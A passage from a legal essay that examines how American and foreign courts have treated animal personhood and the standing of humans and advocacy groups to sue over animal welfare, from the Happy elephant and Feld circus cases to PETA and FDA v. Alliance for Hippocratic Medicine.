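That last step is not entirely convincing. The duty falls on whoever has custody or control of the animal, which can include a stable looking after somebody else's horse, so it is not only a limit on what owners may do with their property. The statute also states that animals feel pain, stress and fear and that people should care for them in ways that minimize these, which suggests that the legislature was concerned for the animals themselves. But this was not enough for Mosiman, because a statute can protect even a human being without letting that person sue for damages. The court found nothing in the neglect law to suggest that the legislature had given animals such a claim.

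The judges also worried about who would speak for the horse. They accepted that a neglected horse wants food and care, but not that he wants to sue his former owner. In a footnote, they gave his name, "Justice", as an example of how people might use him for their own ends. This seems a weak objection to a claim for veterinary bills. A baby does not want to sue anyone either, but a guardian may still recover the cost of the baby's treatment. The court replied that an animal's incapacity is permanent, but some people's incapacity is permanent too.

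The court left the legislature free to create a limited claim that lets a person sue on an animal's behalf for specified damages in specified circumstances. In 2023 the Oregon Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The ABA Journal reports that the trial court had also awarded Vercher $1,500 in lawyers' fees.

### Happy the elephant

The Nonhuman Rights Project, a non-profit group that wants courts to recognize some animals as persons, has relied on habeas corpus instead. Its best-known client is Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years when her case reached New York's highest court. The zoo had put down two of her companions after injury and illness. It kept her next to its only other elephant, Patty, but in a separate enclosure because the two were hostile to each other. The group asked the court to move Happy to a sanctuary. Its experts described elephants'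 self-awareness, memory, empathy and problem-solving, but none commented on Happy's own circumstances.

The group did not claim that the zoo had broken any welfare law, so the case could not show who may enforce one. The group wanted a new right to liberty that would override the rules allowing zoos to keep elephants. If Happy's enclosure had breached the Animal Welfare Act, her lawyers could have pointed to something illegal, but the natural remedy would have been an order to fix the enclosure. New York courts allow habeas corpus for a breach of statute only where ordinary procedures are inadequate.

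The court ruled against Happy by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, writing for the majority, held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings because they are human, so an elephant's intelligence does not matter. The writ also normally leads to immediate release, but everyone agreed that Happy could not go free in New York or in the wild. The majority treated the request for a different kind of captivity as an admission that she had no right to liberty. DiFiore added that any change this large was for the legislature to make.

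Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, thought it irrelevant whether Happy was a "person". He asked whether an elephant's confinement could ever be so cruel that a court should be able to examine it. He relied mainly on history. Courts in England and New York had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property, and to help wives and children under the legal control of husbands and fathers. Judges had also used it to move children from one custodian to another, which answers the majority's point about release fairly well. Wilson would have had the trial court weigh the value of Happy's liberty to her against the zoo's interest in keeping her.

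The majority called the comparison with enslaved people "odious". Wilson had anticipated the charge, and began with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. He claimed only that both captives had suffered in ways that broke no statute, not that the two cases were morally equal. But the history helps Happy less than he suggests. In the *Lemmon* case, where New York freed eight enslaved people in transit to Texas, the first judge relied partly on a state statute that emancipated them. The people these courts freed could also join a class of free people whose rights were already familiar. A court freeing an elephant would have to decide for itself what her liberty consists of, and Wilson's balancing test gives it little guidance.

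Judge Jenny Rivera, who also dissented, based the right to liberty on autonomy. The majority objected that she had not defined autonomy and that the term could cover a vast number of species. It was also unpersuaded by her suggestion that domestic animals are different because they live comfortably among people.

### Colorado, Michigan and two courts abroad

The group lost again in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), a Colorado Supreme Court case about five elderly African elephants named Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. Seven biologists gave evidence for the group, and one said that captivity often damages elephants' brains. The zoo disputed this. The trial judge had to take the group's allegations as true at that early stage, and he accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but he dismissed the case. He held that the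 elephants were not persons, that the group was no better placed to speak for them than the zoo was, and that in any case they were not unlawfully confined, because the group had not alleged that the zoo broke any laws governing zoos.

The Colorado Supreme Court agreed unanimously that the elephants were not persons. The common law sets the scope of habeas corpus in New York, but Colorado sets it by statute, and the court read the statute's phrase "any person" to mean human beings. Colorado's general definition of "person" also includes corporations, trusts and any "other legal entity", so the phrase supports that reading less than the court implied. The statute's reference to someone "restrained of his liberty" supports it better, because that does not describe a trust. The court added that the elephants would have lost under the common law too.

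The ABA Journal quotes Justice Maria Berkenkotter's summary that "because an elephant is not a person, the elephants here do not have standing". Her reasoning combines two questions that Fletcher had kept apart. Colorado's test for standing requires an injury to a *legally protected* interest, so a court that finds no right to liberty will also find no standing. Nonprofit Issues' *Animals Lose Again, Denied Standing to Sue for Rights* reports that the court also said no American court had ever recognized the legal personhood of a nonhuman species, which contradicts the claim about the Colombian hippos. Later in 2025, the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a similar petition for seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo.

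Some courts abroad have been more willing to treat animals as legal persons. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in the city's zoo after her companions died. The judge declared her a nonhuman subject of rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the next year. Happy's lawyers sought almost exactly the same remedy. The Argentine judge did not treat the fact that Cecilia would move from one enclosure to another as a reason to refuse.

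Ecuador's Constitutional Court went further in principle in 2022, but too late to help the animal in the case. Officials had seized Estrellita, a woolly monkey, from a woman who had kept her at home for 18 years, and had sent her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. The woman sought habeas corpus to get her back. The court held that wild animals have rights under the constitution's protections for nature, and that both the removal from the wild and the seizure had violated Estrellita's rights. It ordered the environment ministry to write rules on the treatment of such animals and started the drafting of a law on animal rights. An American court has no comparable constitutional provision to rely on.

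### Must a person be able to bear duties?

The most common reason for refusing animals personhood is that they cannot bear duties. In *Breheny*, the majority wrote that people can accept legal responsibilities, whereas animals can do so "neither individually nor collectively". Appellate courts in New York and Connecticut had reasoned similarly in earlier cases. The idea has some appeal, since people who live under common rules are protected by them and must obey them in return.

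Wilson replied that infants and profoundly disabled adults have rights although they have no duties, and some of them never will. He thought the majority had confused the power to confer rights with the ability to hold them. People can give rights to an elephant even though it cannot give rights to them, and in his view they already do so whenever they pass a law against cruelty. He relied on the idea that every legal duty has a matching right, but that idea shows only that somebody holds the right. Under a cruelty law, the holder might be the state.

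The word "collectively" suggests that the majority might count every human being as a person, including infants, who cannot bear duties themselves, because human beings as a group can. Wilson answered that if rights come from a social contract, one member of a species cannot sign on behalf of another. Sebo similarly argues that a strict contract theory leaves out many human beings, while one that lets the contracting parties protect others could also protect animals. Infants seem to defeat the claim that only those who can bear duties can have rights. The remaining claim is that rights depend on membership of the human species, which needs its own defence.

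Wilson wrote that society gives children and disabled people rights simply because it wants to. This raises the question of why judges, rather than an elected legislature, should decide whether society wants to give rights to elephants. Wilson answered that judges have always been responsible for the common law, and for habeas corpus in particular. That answer is stronger in New York, where the legislature cannot curtail the writ, than in Colorado.

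### Where would it stop?

The *Breheny* majority also worried that if an elephant could challenge her confinement, dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens might be able to as well. Farmers keep many of these animals in far tighter conditions than Happy's. The majority saw no clear rule for which species qualify, who may speak for them or when confinement is unjust, and said that all it could learn from Wilson's dissent was that "elephants qualify, ants do not". It foresaw a flood of petitions and trouble for farming, medical research and even pet ownership.

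Oregon's Farm Bureau and the state's cattle and dairy associations similarly feared that a win for the horse, Justice, would expose meat and dairy producers to suits by activists, according to the East Oregonian's *Animals lack the right to file lawsuits, Oregon Court of Appeals says* (2022). But his claim would have been easier to limit than Happy's, because it covered only animals already guaranteed minimum care by Oregon law, and only cases where someone had failed to provide it.

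Most advocates answer the slippery-slope argument by trying to draw a line below elephants and chimpanzees. Sebo accepts that personhood would extend further, and argues that even insects should count as persons in a minimal sense. He considers four possible bases for personhood: species membership, social contracts, membership of a community, and capacities such as sentience. Each of the last three has a strict version that excludes some humans and a looser version that might include insects.

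Sebo then argues that even a sceptic should take the possibility seriously. Suppose the species view has a one in four chance of being right, and each of the six other versions has a one in eight chance. Suppose also that insects could qualify only under the three looser versions, and have a one in eight chance under each. The chance that insects qualify is then 3 × 1/8 × 1/8, or just under 5%. Sebo thinks even a one in a thousand risk of wronging someone deserves some weight, so he would treat many insects as persons as a precaution. He applies the same reasoning to some future AI systems.

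He does not think this would bring society to a halt. An insect's rights could be few and weak, and they could give way to important human needs, just as a person's right to life allows for self-defence. A court that could not hear billions of claims one by one might hear them together. If the demands were still too great, he says, that would show that the world is tragic, not that insects lack rights. Courts already fail to give many people what they deserve without anyone concluding that those people are not persons.

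This is a good answer to the claim that an inconvenient right cannot exist, but it only partly answers the judges. A 5% chance that a moral theory is correct may be a good reason for a legislature to act, but a judge has to decide what the law is. The law confers legal personhood, so there is no hidden fact about it for a judge to assign odds to. Sebo can reply that he means rights that exist before any law recognizes them, but the judges in these cases wanted a source in existing law. He also says that his argument has few, if any, immediate practical implications, because it leaves open which rights an insect should have and how anyone would enforce them.

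## Harm to a person who sees, eats or works with the animals

Lawyers can avoid the question of personhood by finding a human plaintiff whom an animal's treatment has hurt. The court then considers the plaintiff's distress, work or health. The most common claim is aesthetic injury, the harm of seeing animals or places one cares about in a degraded state. The Supreme Court accepted damage to a valley's scenery as an injury in 1972, and the loss of a particular animal in 1992. It had not said whether seeing a living animal kept in bad conditions also counts. That question came up in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the suits against federal agencies.

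### A researcher and a committee member

The AWA covers a few named species and any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture decides is being used for research, for exhibition or as a pet. In 1971 the Secretary excluded rats, mice and birds by regulation. The ALDF and the Humane Society of the United States, another advocacy group, asked the USDA in 1989 to reconsider. It refused, partly for lack of staff and money. The groups and two individuals sued and won in the trial court. The government did not dispute their standing on appeal, but a federal court must check its own jurisdiction even when no party questions it. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Espy* (1994), the D.C. Circuit ordered the case dismissed because none of the four plaintiffs had standing.

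Patricia Knowles, a psychobiologist, worked from 1972 to 1988 in laboratories that the AWA covers. She said that she lost hundreds of data points because her animals went without food, water or clean cages, and that watching them suffer distressed her. She described pigeons that died or were injured when weighed in cans too small for them. The majority held that Knowles had no current injury, because she had left research six years earlier and would return only if she chose to. It did not decide whether anything she described was an injury in fact.

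Judge Stephen Williams would have let Knowles sue. He compared her lost data to somebody knocking over her test tubes, which would be a concrete injury. On her distress, he thought the difference between seeing laboratory animals treated decently and seeing them treated cruelly was at least as great as the difference between seeing wild animals and not seeing them. He also wondered whether Knowles had left because she could not bear to see the cruelty. If so, the regulation was already harming her by making her choose between her career and more exposure to it. But she had not said this, and the court could not assume it.

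All three judges held that William Strauss, a lawyer, had no injury, even though he had an official role in protecting the animals. The Act requires each laboratory to have an oversight committee, and Strauss sat on one as the member who represents the community's interest in the animals' care. He complained that without federal standards for rats and mice he had nothing to measure his laboratory against. The judges treated his wish to do the job properly as a wish to see the law enforced. He had not said that anything he saw upset him, and a person who found the animals painful to look at could perhaps have sued.

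The two groups' claims about their own work also failed. The decision left rats and mice outside the Act, with no appellate ruling on whether the Secretary was allowed to exclude them.

### Marc Jurnove at the Game Farm

Unlike Knowles, Jurnove, the rescue worker who complained about the Long Island Game Farm, could say he was still visiting the animals. He first went there in May 1995 to check on some ponies, then walked round to look at the other animals. Barney, a large male chimpanzee, was alone in a holding area where he could not see or hear another primate. Samantha, a Japanese snow macaque, lived out of sight of the other primates and had only a swing, which she did not use.

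Jurnove contacted the USDA and other agencies the next day. He took photographs in July and videos in August and September, then stopped going when he needed surgery. When he returned in April 1996, he found the animals in the same conditions. The USDA inspected the farm at least four times. Its inspectors found a few violations, including some involving fencing, but otherwise reported that the farm was following the rules. Jurnove ended his sworn statement by saying he would be back within several weeks.

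The clean inspection reports helped his lawyers, who argued that Barney's isolation was legal under the USDA's regulation but illegal under the AWA, so the regulation must be unlawful. The Act calls for "minimum requirements" for primates' psychological well-being, but the regulation relied heavily on plans that each zoo, dealer and laboratory wrote for itself, following professional standards and its own vet's directions. A facility could keep a primate where it could not see or hear others if the vet decided that company would endanger the animal. The lawyers could not rely on slack inspections instead, because the trial judge had held that courts generally do not review an agency's enforcement decisions, and they had not appealed against that ruling.

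A three-judge panel dismissed the case in 1997. The full court reheard it and held in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman* (1998) that Jurnove had standing. Animal People's *Activists gain standing to sue to enforce Animal Welfare Act* (1998) reports that seven of the eleven judges formed the majority. Valerie Stanley, the ALDF lawyer who had worked on the issue since 1988, called the ruling a landmark.

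### Was it an injury?

Judge Patricia Wald, writing for the majority, relied on Jurnove having seen these particular animals himself and planning to see them again. His injury was still personal to him even if other visitors were just as upset. The government also argued that he had caused his own injury by going to the farm as an investigator. Wald answered that he had gone to investigate horses, and had looked at the primates because he liked exotic animals.

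She then took up the question the Supreme Court had left open. Courts had often let people sue over rivers that were polluted but not destroyed, including a birdwatcher who disliked the water's brown colour and smell. Wald saw no reason to treat animals differently. She thought it made no sense that a person could suffer aesthetic injury when the government let a species die out but not when it left animals in "a persistent state of suffering", which she thought could be worse to see.

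Judge David Sentelle, dissenting with three colleagues, replied that the earlier animal cases all involved a threat to the animals' numbers. He thought a court could tell whether there would be fewer seals to watch, but that what counts as "humane" depends on the observer. Jurnove liked to see primates in groups, but somebody else might prefer them alone, in brightly coloured cages, or with Mozart playing all day. On the majority's theory, he argued, each of these people would suffer an injury when a zoo did things differently.

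At oral argument somebody had suggested, "not altogether facetiously" in Wald's words, that a sadist might say the sight of well-kept animals spoiled his visit. Wald answered that an injury must be to a *legally protected* interest, and that the Animal Welfare Act protects no interest in cruelty. Sentelle objected that she was confusing the zone-of-interests test, which comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, with injury in fact, which comes from the Constitution.

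His objection has some force, because on Wald's account what counts as a constitutional injury depends partly on the content of the statute. If Congress repealed the welfare rules, the same visitor could be just as upset by the same cage and have no claim. But the worry about taste seems exaggerated. A judge can decide whether a regulation sets minimum requirements for primates' well-being without finding out what Jurnove enjoys looking at.

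### Did the government cause it, and could a court cure it?

The Game Farm, not the USDA, kept Barney alone, and no regulation required it to. Sentelle thought this settled the matter. He called the idea that the government causes whatever it fails to prevent "frightening". He would have compared the regulation with the situation before the USDA acted, when there was no rule about isolation either.

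Wald compared the existing regulation with the one the Act required on Jurnove's reading. In earlier cases the Supreme Court had let travel agents challenge a ruling that allowed banks to sell travel services, though the ruling did not require any bank to sell them. Sentelle distinguished those cases because the regulator had expressly approved the harmful conduct. The underlying disagreement is about what the Act does. If the Act itself forbids inhumane cages, a regulation that permits them takes away a protection, but if it only tells the Secretary to write rules, a zoo may do as it likes until he writes them. Wald adopted Jurnove's reading for the time being, since a court deciding standing normally assumes the plaintiff is right about the law.

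On redressability, Wald reasoned that stricter rules would lead the farm to either improve the cages or close. If it closed, the animals would move somewhere that obeyed the law, and Jurnove might visit them there. She reasoned that he could sue even though the USDA might choose not to enforce the new rules, because the Supreme Court had recently allowed voters to sue the Federal Election Commission although the commission might have declined to act even if they were right about the law.

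Sentelle replied that nobody knew how many swings would satisfy Jurnove. He added that if the farm sold its primates to a distant zoo, Jurnove, who liked to visit animals near his home, might never see them again. The second point raises a problem for any suit of this kind. Redressability concerns only the human injury, so the plaintiff's interests and the animal's can conflict when a court decides what to order. The best outcome for Barney might be a sanctuary closed to visitors, which would do nothing for Jurnove's enjoyment of the Game Farm.

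Jurnove also had to fall within the Act's zone of interests, which the groups in *Espy* had failed to do. Wald pointed out that zoos exist for their visitors. Before Congress extended the Act to exhibitors in 1970, it had heard how bad conditions affected people who came to see the animals, and its members had encouraged humane societies to keep monitoring conditions. The Act also sets up oversight committees for laboratories but not for zoos, which made it more plausible that Congress expected visitors to monitor zoos.

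### Winning standing and losing the case

Jurnove had won only the right to argue that the regulation was unlawful, and in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman* (2000) a three-judge panel rejected the argument. Judge Williams, who had wanted to hear Knowles's claim in 1994, wrote for the panel that the regulation did contain fixed requirements, such as minimum cage sizes based on a primate's weight and limits on restraints.

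The harder issue was whether primates had to be given company. In 1989 the USDA had proposed requiring facilities to house primates in groups whenever possible, because scientists regarded isolation as psychologically damaging to social animals. It dropped the proposal after receiving thousands of comments. The University of Chicago warned that group housing could spread disease and that even compatible primates threaten, chase and wound one another. Primates also include more than 240 species, from marmosets weighing under half a pound to gorillas of up to 500 pounds, and some live almost alone in the wild. Williams thought that a regulator working "on the borders of the unknown" could reasonably choose a flexible rule. So after five years of visits and litigation, the law did not require the Game Farm to find Barney a companion.

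Jurnove's victory on standing was more useful to Kristine Gausz, a psychology student at Beaver College in Pennsylvania whose course required her to take part in experiments on rats. She said that the rats lacked adequate housing, water, food and veterinary care, that seeing them in this condition disturbed her, and that she had spent her own time and money looking after them. She joined an advocacy foundation and a private company in a new challenge to the exclusion of rats, mice and birds.

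The government argued that Gausz's case differed from Jurnove's because he had been at a zoo for pleasure, while she was in a laboratory for work. In *Alternatives Research & Development Foundation v. Glickman* (2000), Judge Ellen Huvelle found no basis for this distinction, because the AWA is about the care of animals in both places. She adopted Williams's view from *Espy* that a person's reason for being near the animals should not matter. The government also argued that Gausz could have looked after the rats herself, but the laboratory had turned her down for a job that would have put her in charge of their care, and its staff would not consider a test that did not use animals.

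LSU's *ARDF v Glickman II*, a sceptical commentary, blames the outcome partly on trial judges in Washington, whom it describes as very hostile to federal agencies. But Huvelle had little choice on standing, because she was bound by a decision the full appeals court had made two years earlier. She refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the exclusion was reasonable. The trial court in *Espy* had ruled against the USDA on the exclusion in 1992, but the D.C. Circuit set that judgment aside for lack of standing. The USDA settled Gausz's case later in 2000 by agreeing to start work on new rules. Congress first blocked the money for them, then in 2002 amended the AWA itself to exclude birds, rats and mice bred for research. A student who sees neglected laboratory rats today may be as distressed as Gausz was, but the USDA can no longer lift the exclusion because it is now in the statute.

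The Ninth Circuit came close to adopting the same approach to standing. Williams's opinion upholding the primate rules had mentioned a 1999 draft policy in which the USDA explained to zoos and laboratories what the rules required. The department later abandoned the draft, and the ALDF and several individuals sued. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Veneman* (2006), a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that they could sue. The court then agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and in 2007 it vacated the panel's opinion, so the opinion has no force as precedent. Lawyers still sometimes cite its reasoning.

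In August 2025 a federal court allowed plaintiffs to go ahead with a challenge to the licence of Yellowstone Bear World, a wildlife park in Idaho. Like Jurnove's win in 1998, the ruling only lets the plaintiffs argue their case. It does not decide whether the USDA should have licensed the park.

### Tom Rider and the circus elephants

The government never contested Jurnove's account of his feelings. *ASPCA v. Feld Entertainment* shows what can happen when a defendant does.

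Tom Rider looked after Asian elephants at the Ringling Bros. and Barnum & Bailey circus from June 1997 to November 1999, feeding and watering them and cleaning up after them. Handlers controlled the elephants with bullhooks, rods two to three feet long with a metal point and hook at one end, and chained them on trains and between performances. In 2000 Rider and several advocacy groups sued the circus's owner, Feld Entertainment, under the Endangered Species Act, arguing that the hooks and chains harmed and harassed an endangered species without a permit. Because the Act lets private parties sue violators directly, Rider did not have to show how a regulator's decision had led to his injury.

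Judge Emmet Sullivan dismissed the case in 2001, comparing Rider to Knowles because Rider had left the circus and no longer saw the elephants. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in *American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals v. Ringling Bros.* (2003). Rider had said that he loved the elephants and wanted to visit them, but would not go while the circus mistreated them, because seeing it would hurt him. The court held that this could be a present injury. Judge Williams, who was on the panel, had imagined a very similar dilemma for Knowles nine years before.

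Feld owned 54 Asian elephants. Sullivan ruled that the plaintiffs could not sue over 21 that it had bred in captivity and held under a federal permit, because only the government can enforce such a permit. He then limited the case to the elephants Rider had worked with, since Rider's attachment to them was the whole basis for standing. That left seven: Karen, Nicole, Lutzi, Zina, Mysore, Susan and Jewell. Sullivan's 2009 opinion in *ASPCA v. Feld Entertainment* records that five of them had by then moved to the company's breeding and retirement centre in Florida, which was closed to the public.

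The trial lasted six weeks, with about thirty witnesses, and discredited Rider's evidence. Between March 2000 and December 2008, the groups suing with him and an organisation their lawyers ran had paid him at least $190,000. This was his only income, and in written answers he had falsely denied getting any money from them. He did some media and educational work in return, but Sullivan found that the main purpose of the payments was to keep him in the lawsuit.

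Rider also struggled to remember the elephants' names in two depositions. He could not pick them out on video, not even the one with an unusual swayed back, and he had called one a "killer elephant" who hated him. He had passed up chances to visit elephants away from the circus. After leaving Ringling, supposedly because he could not bear the mistreatment, he had used a bullhook himself at a circus in Europe. Sullivan concluded that Rider was "essentially a paid plaintiff" and had not proved any real attachment to the seven elephants.

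On appeal, Rider argued that Sullivan had demanded an obsession with elephants when the law required only a personal attachment. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals v. Feld Entertainment* (2011), Judge David Tatel held that Sullivan had applied the right test and had disbelieved Rider. An attachment to a particular animal can support a claim, but having worked with the animal is not enough without distress at its treatment. The plaintiffs lost even though Tatel assumed, for the purposes of the appeal, that the hooks and chains were illegal.

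Of the other groups, only the Animal Protection Institute, which joined in 2006, still claimed standing of its own. It said that the circus had deprived it of information that would have been public in a permit application, and had forced it to spend money on campaigning. Sullivan had answered that the part of the Act the Institute was suing under did not require Feld to disclose anything, and that there was no evidence the Institute would spend less on captive animals if it won. The 2011 ruling also rejected both claims.

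Feld sued the groups and their lawyers for racketeering over the payments to Rider, in the case that became *Feld Entertainment Inc. v. ASPCA*. The ASPCA settled in December 2012 for $9.3 million, without admitting liability, and most of the other defendants settled in May 2014 for $15.75 million. After fourteen years of litigation, no court had decided whether the hooks and chains broke the law. Ringling retired its touring elephants in 2016.

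A former employee with Rider's job, a good memory and no payments could have won on standing in *Feld*. But the case shows a weakness in basing standing on a person's feelings instead of the animal's injury. Most of the evidence about Rider's character was irrelevant to whether a bullhook hurts an elephant, and once the court disbelieved him, it could not consider the evidence that was relevant.

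### Farmed animals, and people who eat them

Aesthetic injury is much harder to use in cases about farmed animals. People don't pay to visit chicken sheds or slaughterhouses, and a shopper upset by reading about them has not seen a particular animal there. The AWA excludes farm animals raised for food, so even a visitor who got in would usually have no federal standard of care to rely on. Lawyers have therefore looked for other injuries, mainly to people who eat the animals or handle them at work.

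*Baur v. Veneman* (2003) was about "downed" cattle, which are too sick or badly hurt to stand. Michael Baur, who ate meat, wanted the USDA to keep them out of the food supply. Downed cattle are more likely to have bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which can cause a fatal brain disease in people who eat infected beef. The government argued that Baur's fear was speculative because nobody had found BSE in American cattle.

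The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, held that a greater risk of disease was enough of an injury at that early stage, but only in suits about food and drug safety. The court also relied on the government's own studies and statements, which supported much of what Baur said about downed cattle, and on the fact that the risk came from an established policy of letting them through inspection. A week later the USDA announced the first American case of BSE, in a cow from Washington State, and it soon banned most downed cattle from human food.

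Baur's argument depended on a danger to people, so he would not have had a case if the meat had been safe, however much the cattle suffered. His suit would probably still have helped cows that cannot walk. They may suffer badly when workers drag them to slaughter, and a ban makes that less profitable.

The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 covers cattle, pigs, sheep, some other named animals "and other livestock". In *Levine v. Vilsack* (2009), consumers and poultry workers challenged the USDA's 2005 announcement that this did not include poultry. The plaintiffs said the usual methods of killing birds raised the risk of food poisoning and made the workplace more dangerous. The trial court found that they had standing, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed because winning would not remedy their injuries.

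In 1978, Congress repealed the 1958 Act's enforcement provision and put enforcement into the Federal Meat Inspection Act, which did not cover chickens. So even if a judge declared that chickens were "livestock" under the 1958 Act, slaughterhouses could go on as before unless the Secretary separately decided to bring poultry under the meat inspection law, which he was free not to do.

*Levine* and *Baur* are compatible, since the Ninth Circuit did not say in *Levine* that disease was the wrong kind of harm. In Jurnove's case, the D.C. Circuit was not troubled that the USDA might fail to enforce a better primate rule, because the rule would at least have been binding and the USDA usually enforces such rules. In *Levine*, by contrast, a favourable judgment would not have produced a binding rule. An injured plaintiff therefore still has to consider which statute the judge would be interpreting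 and whether the judgment would require anyone to act differently.

### Does an animal need an audience?

Critics object that if standing depends on a spectator's injury, an animal's legal protection depends on who sees it. Owners could then benefit from keeping animals out of public view. Five of the seven elephants in *Feld* lived where the public could not see them, so no ticket-holder could have replaced Rider as plaintiff in a suit about their treatment.

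Defenders can reply that one witness may be able to help many animals she has never seen. Jurnove visited a single farm, but he challenged a regulation that covered every licensed zoo, dealer and primate laboratory in the country. If he had won, the new standard would also have applied in places closed to the public. This approach works less well in suits against a private owner than in suits against a regulator. Sullivan, for example, limited Rider's case to the elephants he knew.

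A second reply is that people work and study inside closed buildings. Gausz was a student in a laboratory, and the decision in her favour did not depend on public access. Workers and researchers also see more than visitors do, and can often identify the animals. But they have more to lose by suing, and the people most distressed by the work are likely to leave, as Rider said he had. Knowles lost because she had left. The 2003 ruling in Rider's case softened this by recognising an injury when someone wants to return but the mistreatment stops them, though this does not help a person who never wants to see the place again.

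The objection is strongest for farmed animals, where both replies tend to fail. An employee at a poultry plant may see thousands of birds a day, none for more than a few seconds, so she would struggle to claim an attachment to a particular one. Even if a court accepted her distress as an injury, she would need a law that the plant or the USDA was breaking, and after *Levine* there is no such law that a judge could usefully apply to the birds' treatment at slaughter.

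## Harm to an advocacy group: money spent and information withheld

An advocacy group can sometimes sue over animals that none of its members has ever seen, if the breach of the law has harmed the group itself. This would avoid the problem of closed buildings, because a group can lose money or information even if a slaughterhouse bars visitors. Animal groups have mostly claimed two kinds of harm. Organisational injury is harm to a group's own activities, such as an advice service it runs. Informational injury is the denial of information that a statute entitles the plaintiff to have.

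A group can also sue over harm to its members, rather than harm to itself, if at least one member could have sued alone, the case fits the group's purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. The Sierra Club could have done this in 1972 by naming a member who hiked in the valley. Because the injury must be a member's, the group still needs a member who has seen the animals, eaten the meat or worked in the building.

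### Havens Realty v. Coleman

The leading case on organisational injury is about housing discrimination. Havens Realty ran two apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia. Its staff allegedly told black people who asked that no apartments were available, while telling white people that some were. HOME, a fair-housing organisation, counselled people looking for homes and investigated complaints of discrimination. It sent "testers" to pose as renters and find out what the staff would tell them, then joined the testers in suing the company.

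In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that HOME could sue for harm to itself. Havens Realty's false statements had frustrated HOME's counselling and referrals, and HOME had to spend money finding and correcting them. The Court called this a "concrete and demonstrable injury to the organization's activities" that drained its resources, and distinguished it from a setback to a group's abstract social interests.

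Lawyers could read this narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the injury was the disruption of a service, and the cost was only evidence of it. On the broad reading, the cost was itself an injury, so any group that had to spend money because someone broke the law could sue. The broad reading was more attractive to animal groups because they mostly run campaigns and investigations.

### PETA and the birds

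PETA succeeded with something close to the broad reading in *PETA v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The 2002 amendment excluded birds bred for research from the AWA but left other birds covered, such as those in zoos and the pet trade. The USDA had not written standards for birds, though, and was not applying its general standards to them. PETA said that it therefore had no bird inspection reports to share with the public and nobody at the department to act on its complaints, so it had to spend its own money investigating cruelty to birds and seeking help elsewhere.

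The D.C. Circuit held that this gave PETA standing. Under its test, a group has standing if it spends resources "in response to, and to counteract" the effects of the defendant's allegedly unlawful conduct. Judge Patricia Millett accepted that the circuit's earlier decisions supported PETA but doubted that they were consistent with the ordinary rules of standing. PETA still lost the case because it could not identify a specific step that the AWA required the department to take.

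Millett's unease is understandable. The defendant had given HOME's clients false information, which HOME had to correct. The USDA had only failed to regulate other people, without telling PETA's supporters anything false, and PETA had tried to make up for that failure. If this was an injury, a well-funded group could probably show one whenever an agency neglected a subject the group cared about.

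### The Supreme Court narrows the rule

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that kind of argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Several associations of anti-abortion doctors had challenged decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that made the abortion pill mifepristone easier to get. The associations said the decisions had forced them to conduct their own studies of the drug, educate the public about its risks, and spend considerable time and money on petitions to the agency.

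The Court held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes. The Court called *Havens* an unusual case that courts should not extend beyond its context. Havens Realty had interfered directly with HOME's core business, much as a manufacturer harms a shop by selling it defective goods. The FDA had done nothing to stop the doctors' associations from researching or campaigning.

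Judge Stoll, in *International Rights Advocates v. Mullin* (2026), reads the two decisions as distinguishing groups whose activities the defendant has impeded from groups whose policy aims it has set back. She treats *Abigail Alliance* (2006), an older D.C. Circuit case, as still useful. In that case, a group that advised terminally ill patients could sue over limits on experimental drugs because it had to divert time from its usual counselling, advocacy and education to helping people deal with the limits. So a group that runs a service can still have standing. PETA's test, which asked only whether a group had spent money to counteract unlawful conduct, is much harder to defend.

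Eight weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling, the D.C. Circuit held in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Vilsack* (2024) that the ALDF lacked standing to challenge the USDA's approval of images on Perdue chicken packaging. The ALDF thought the images misled shoppers about how the birds had lived. Duane Morris' *D.C. Circuit Bounces Animal Rights Case on Standing Grounds*, a law-firm commentary hostile to such suits, argues that the groups behind them want to use the cost of litigation to end meat-eating and don't really care about transparency. That may be true of some groups, but it has no bearing on whether a label is misleading. A shopper who paid extra because of the picture would be a more natural plaintiff, since she would have lost her own money.

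### Two suits over pigs

An advocacy group's standing can depend on how a court describes its spending, as two cases from western New York show. Both are called *Farm Sanctuary v. United States Department of Agriculture*, and many of the same groups brought them. Chief Judge Elizabeth Wolford decided both in 2023.

The first was about downed pigs, which the USDA still lets slaughterhouses kill for food, though it bans this for downed cattle. In 2014 the groups petitioned the department to extend the ban to pigs. The department refused in 2019, saying that its rules and inspections already ensured humane handling and kept diseased animals out of the food supply. The groups then sued, relying on a 2002 law that told the Secretary of Agriculture to investigate livestock that cannot walk, report to Congress, and make rules on their treatment if he thought them necessary. The department had sent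 Congress reports in 2004 and 2006, but the groups said it had never investigated pigs.

Wolford let the case go ahead in June 2021. According to animallaw.info, she thought the groups had plausibly alleged that they had to divert resources from their most important work. Shortly afterwards the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind her, made the test stricter in *Connecticut Parents Union v. Russell-Tucker* (2021). A group that a rule does not directly regulate must now show "an involuntary material burden on its established core activities". Greater demand for a group's existing services can be such a burden, but the cost of activities it chooses to start usually isn't.

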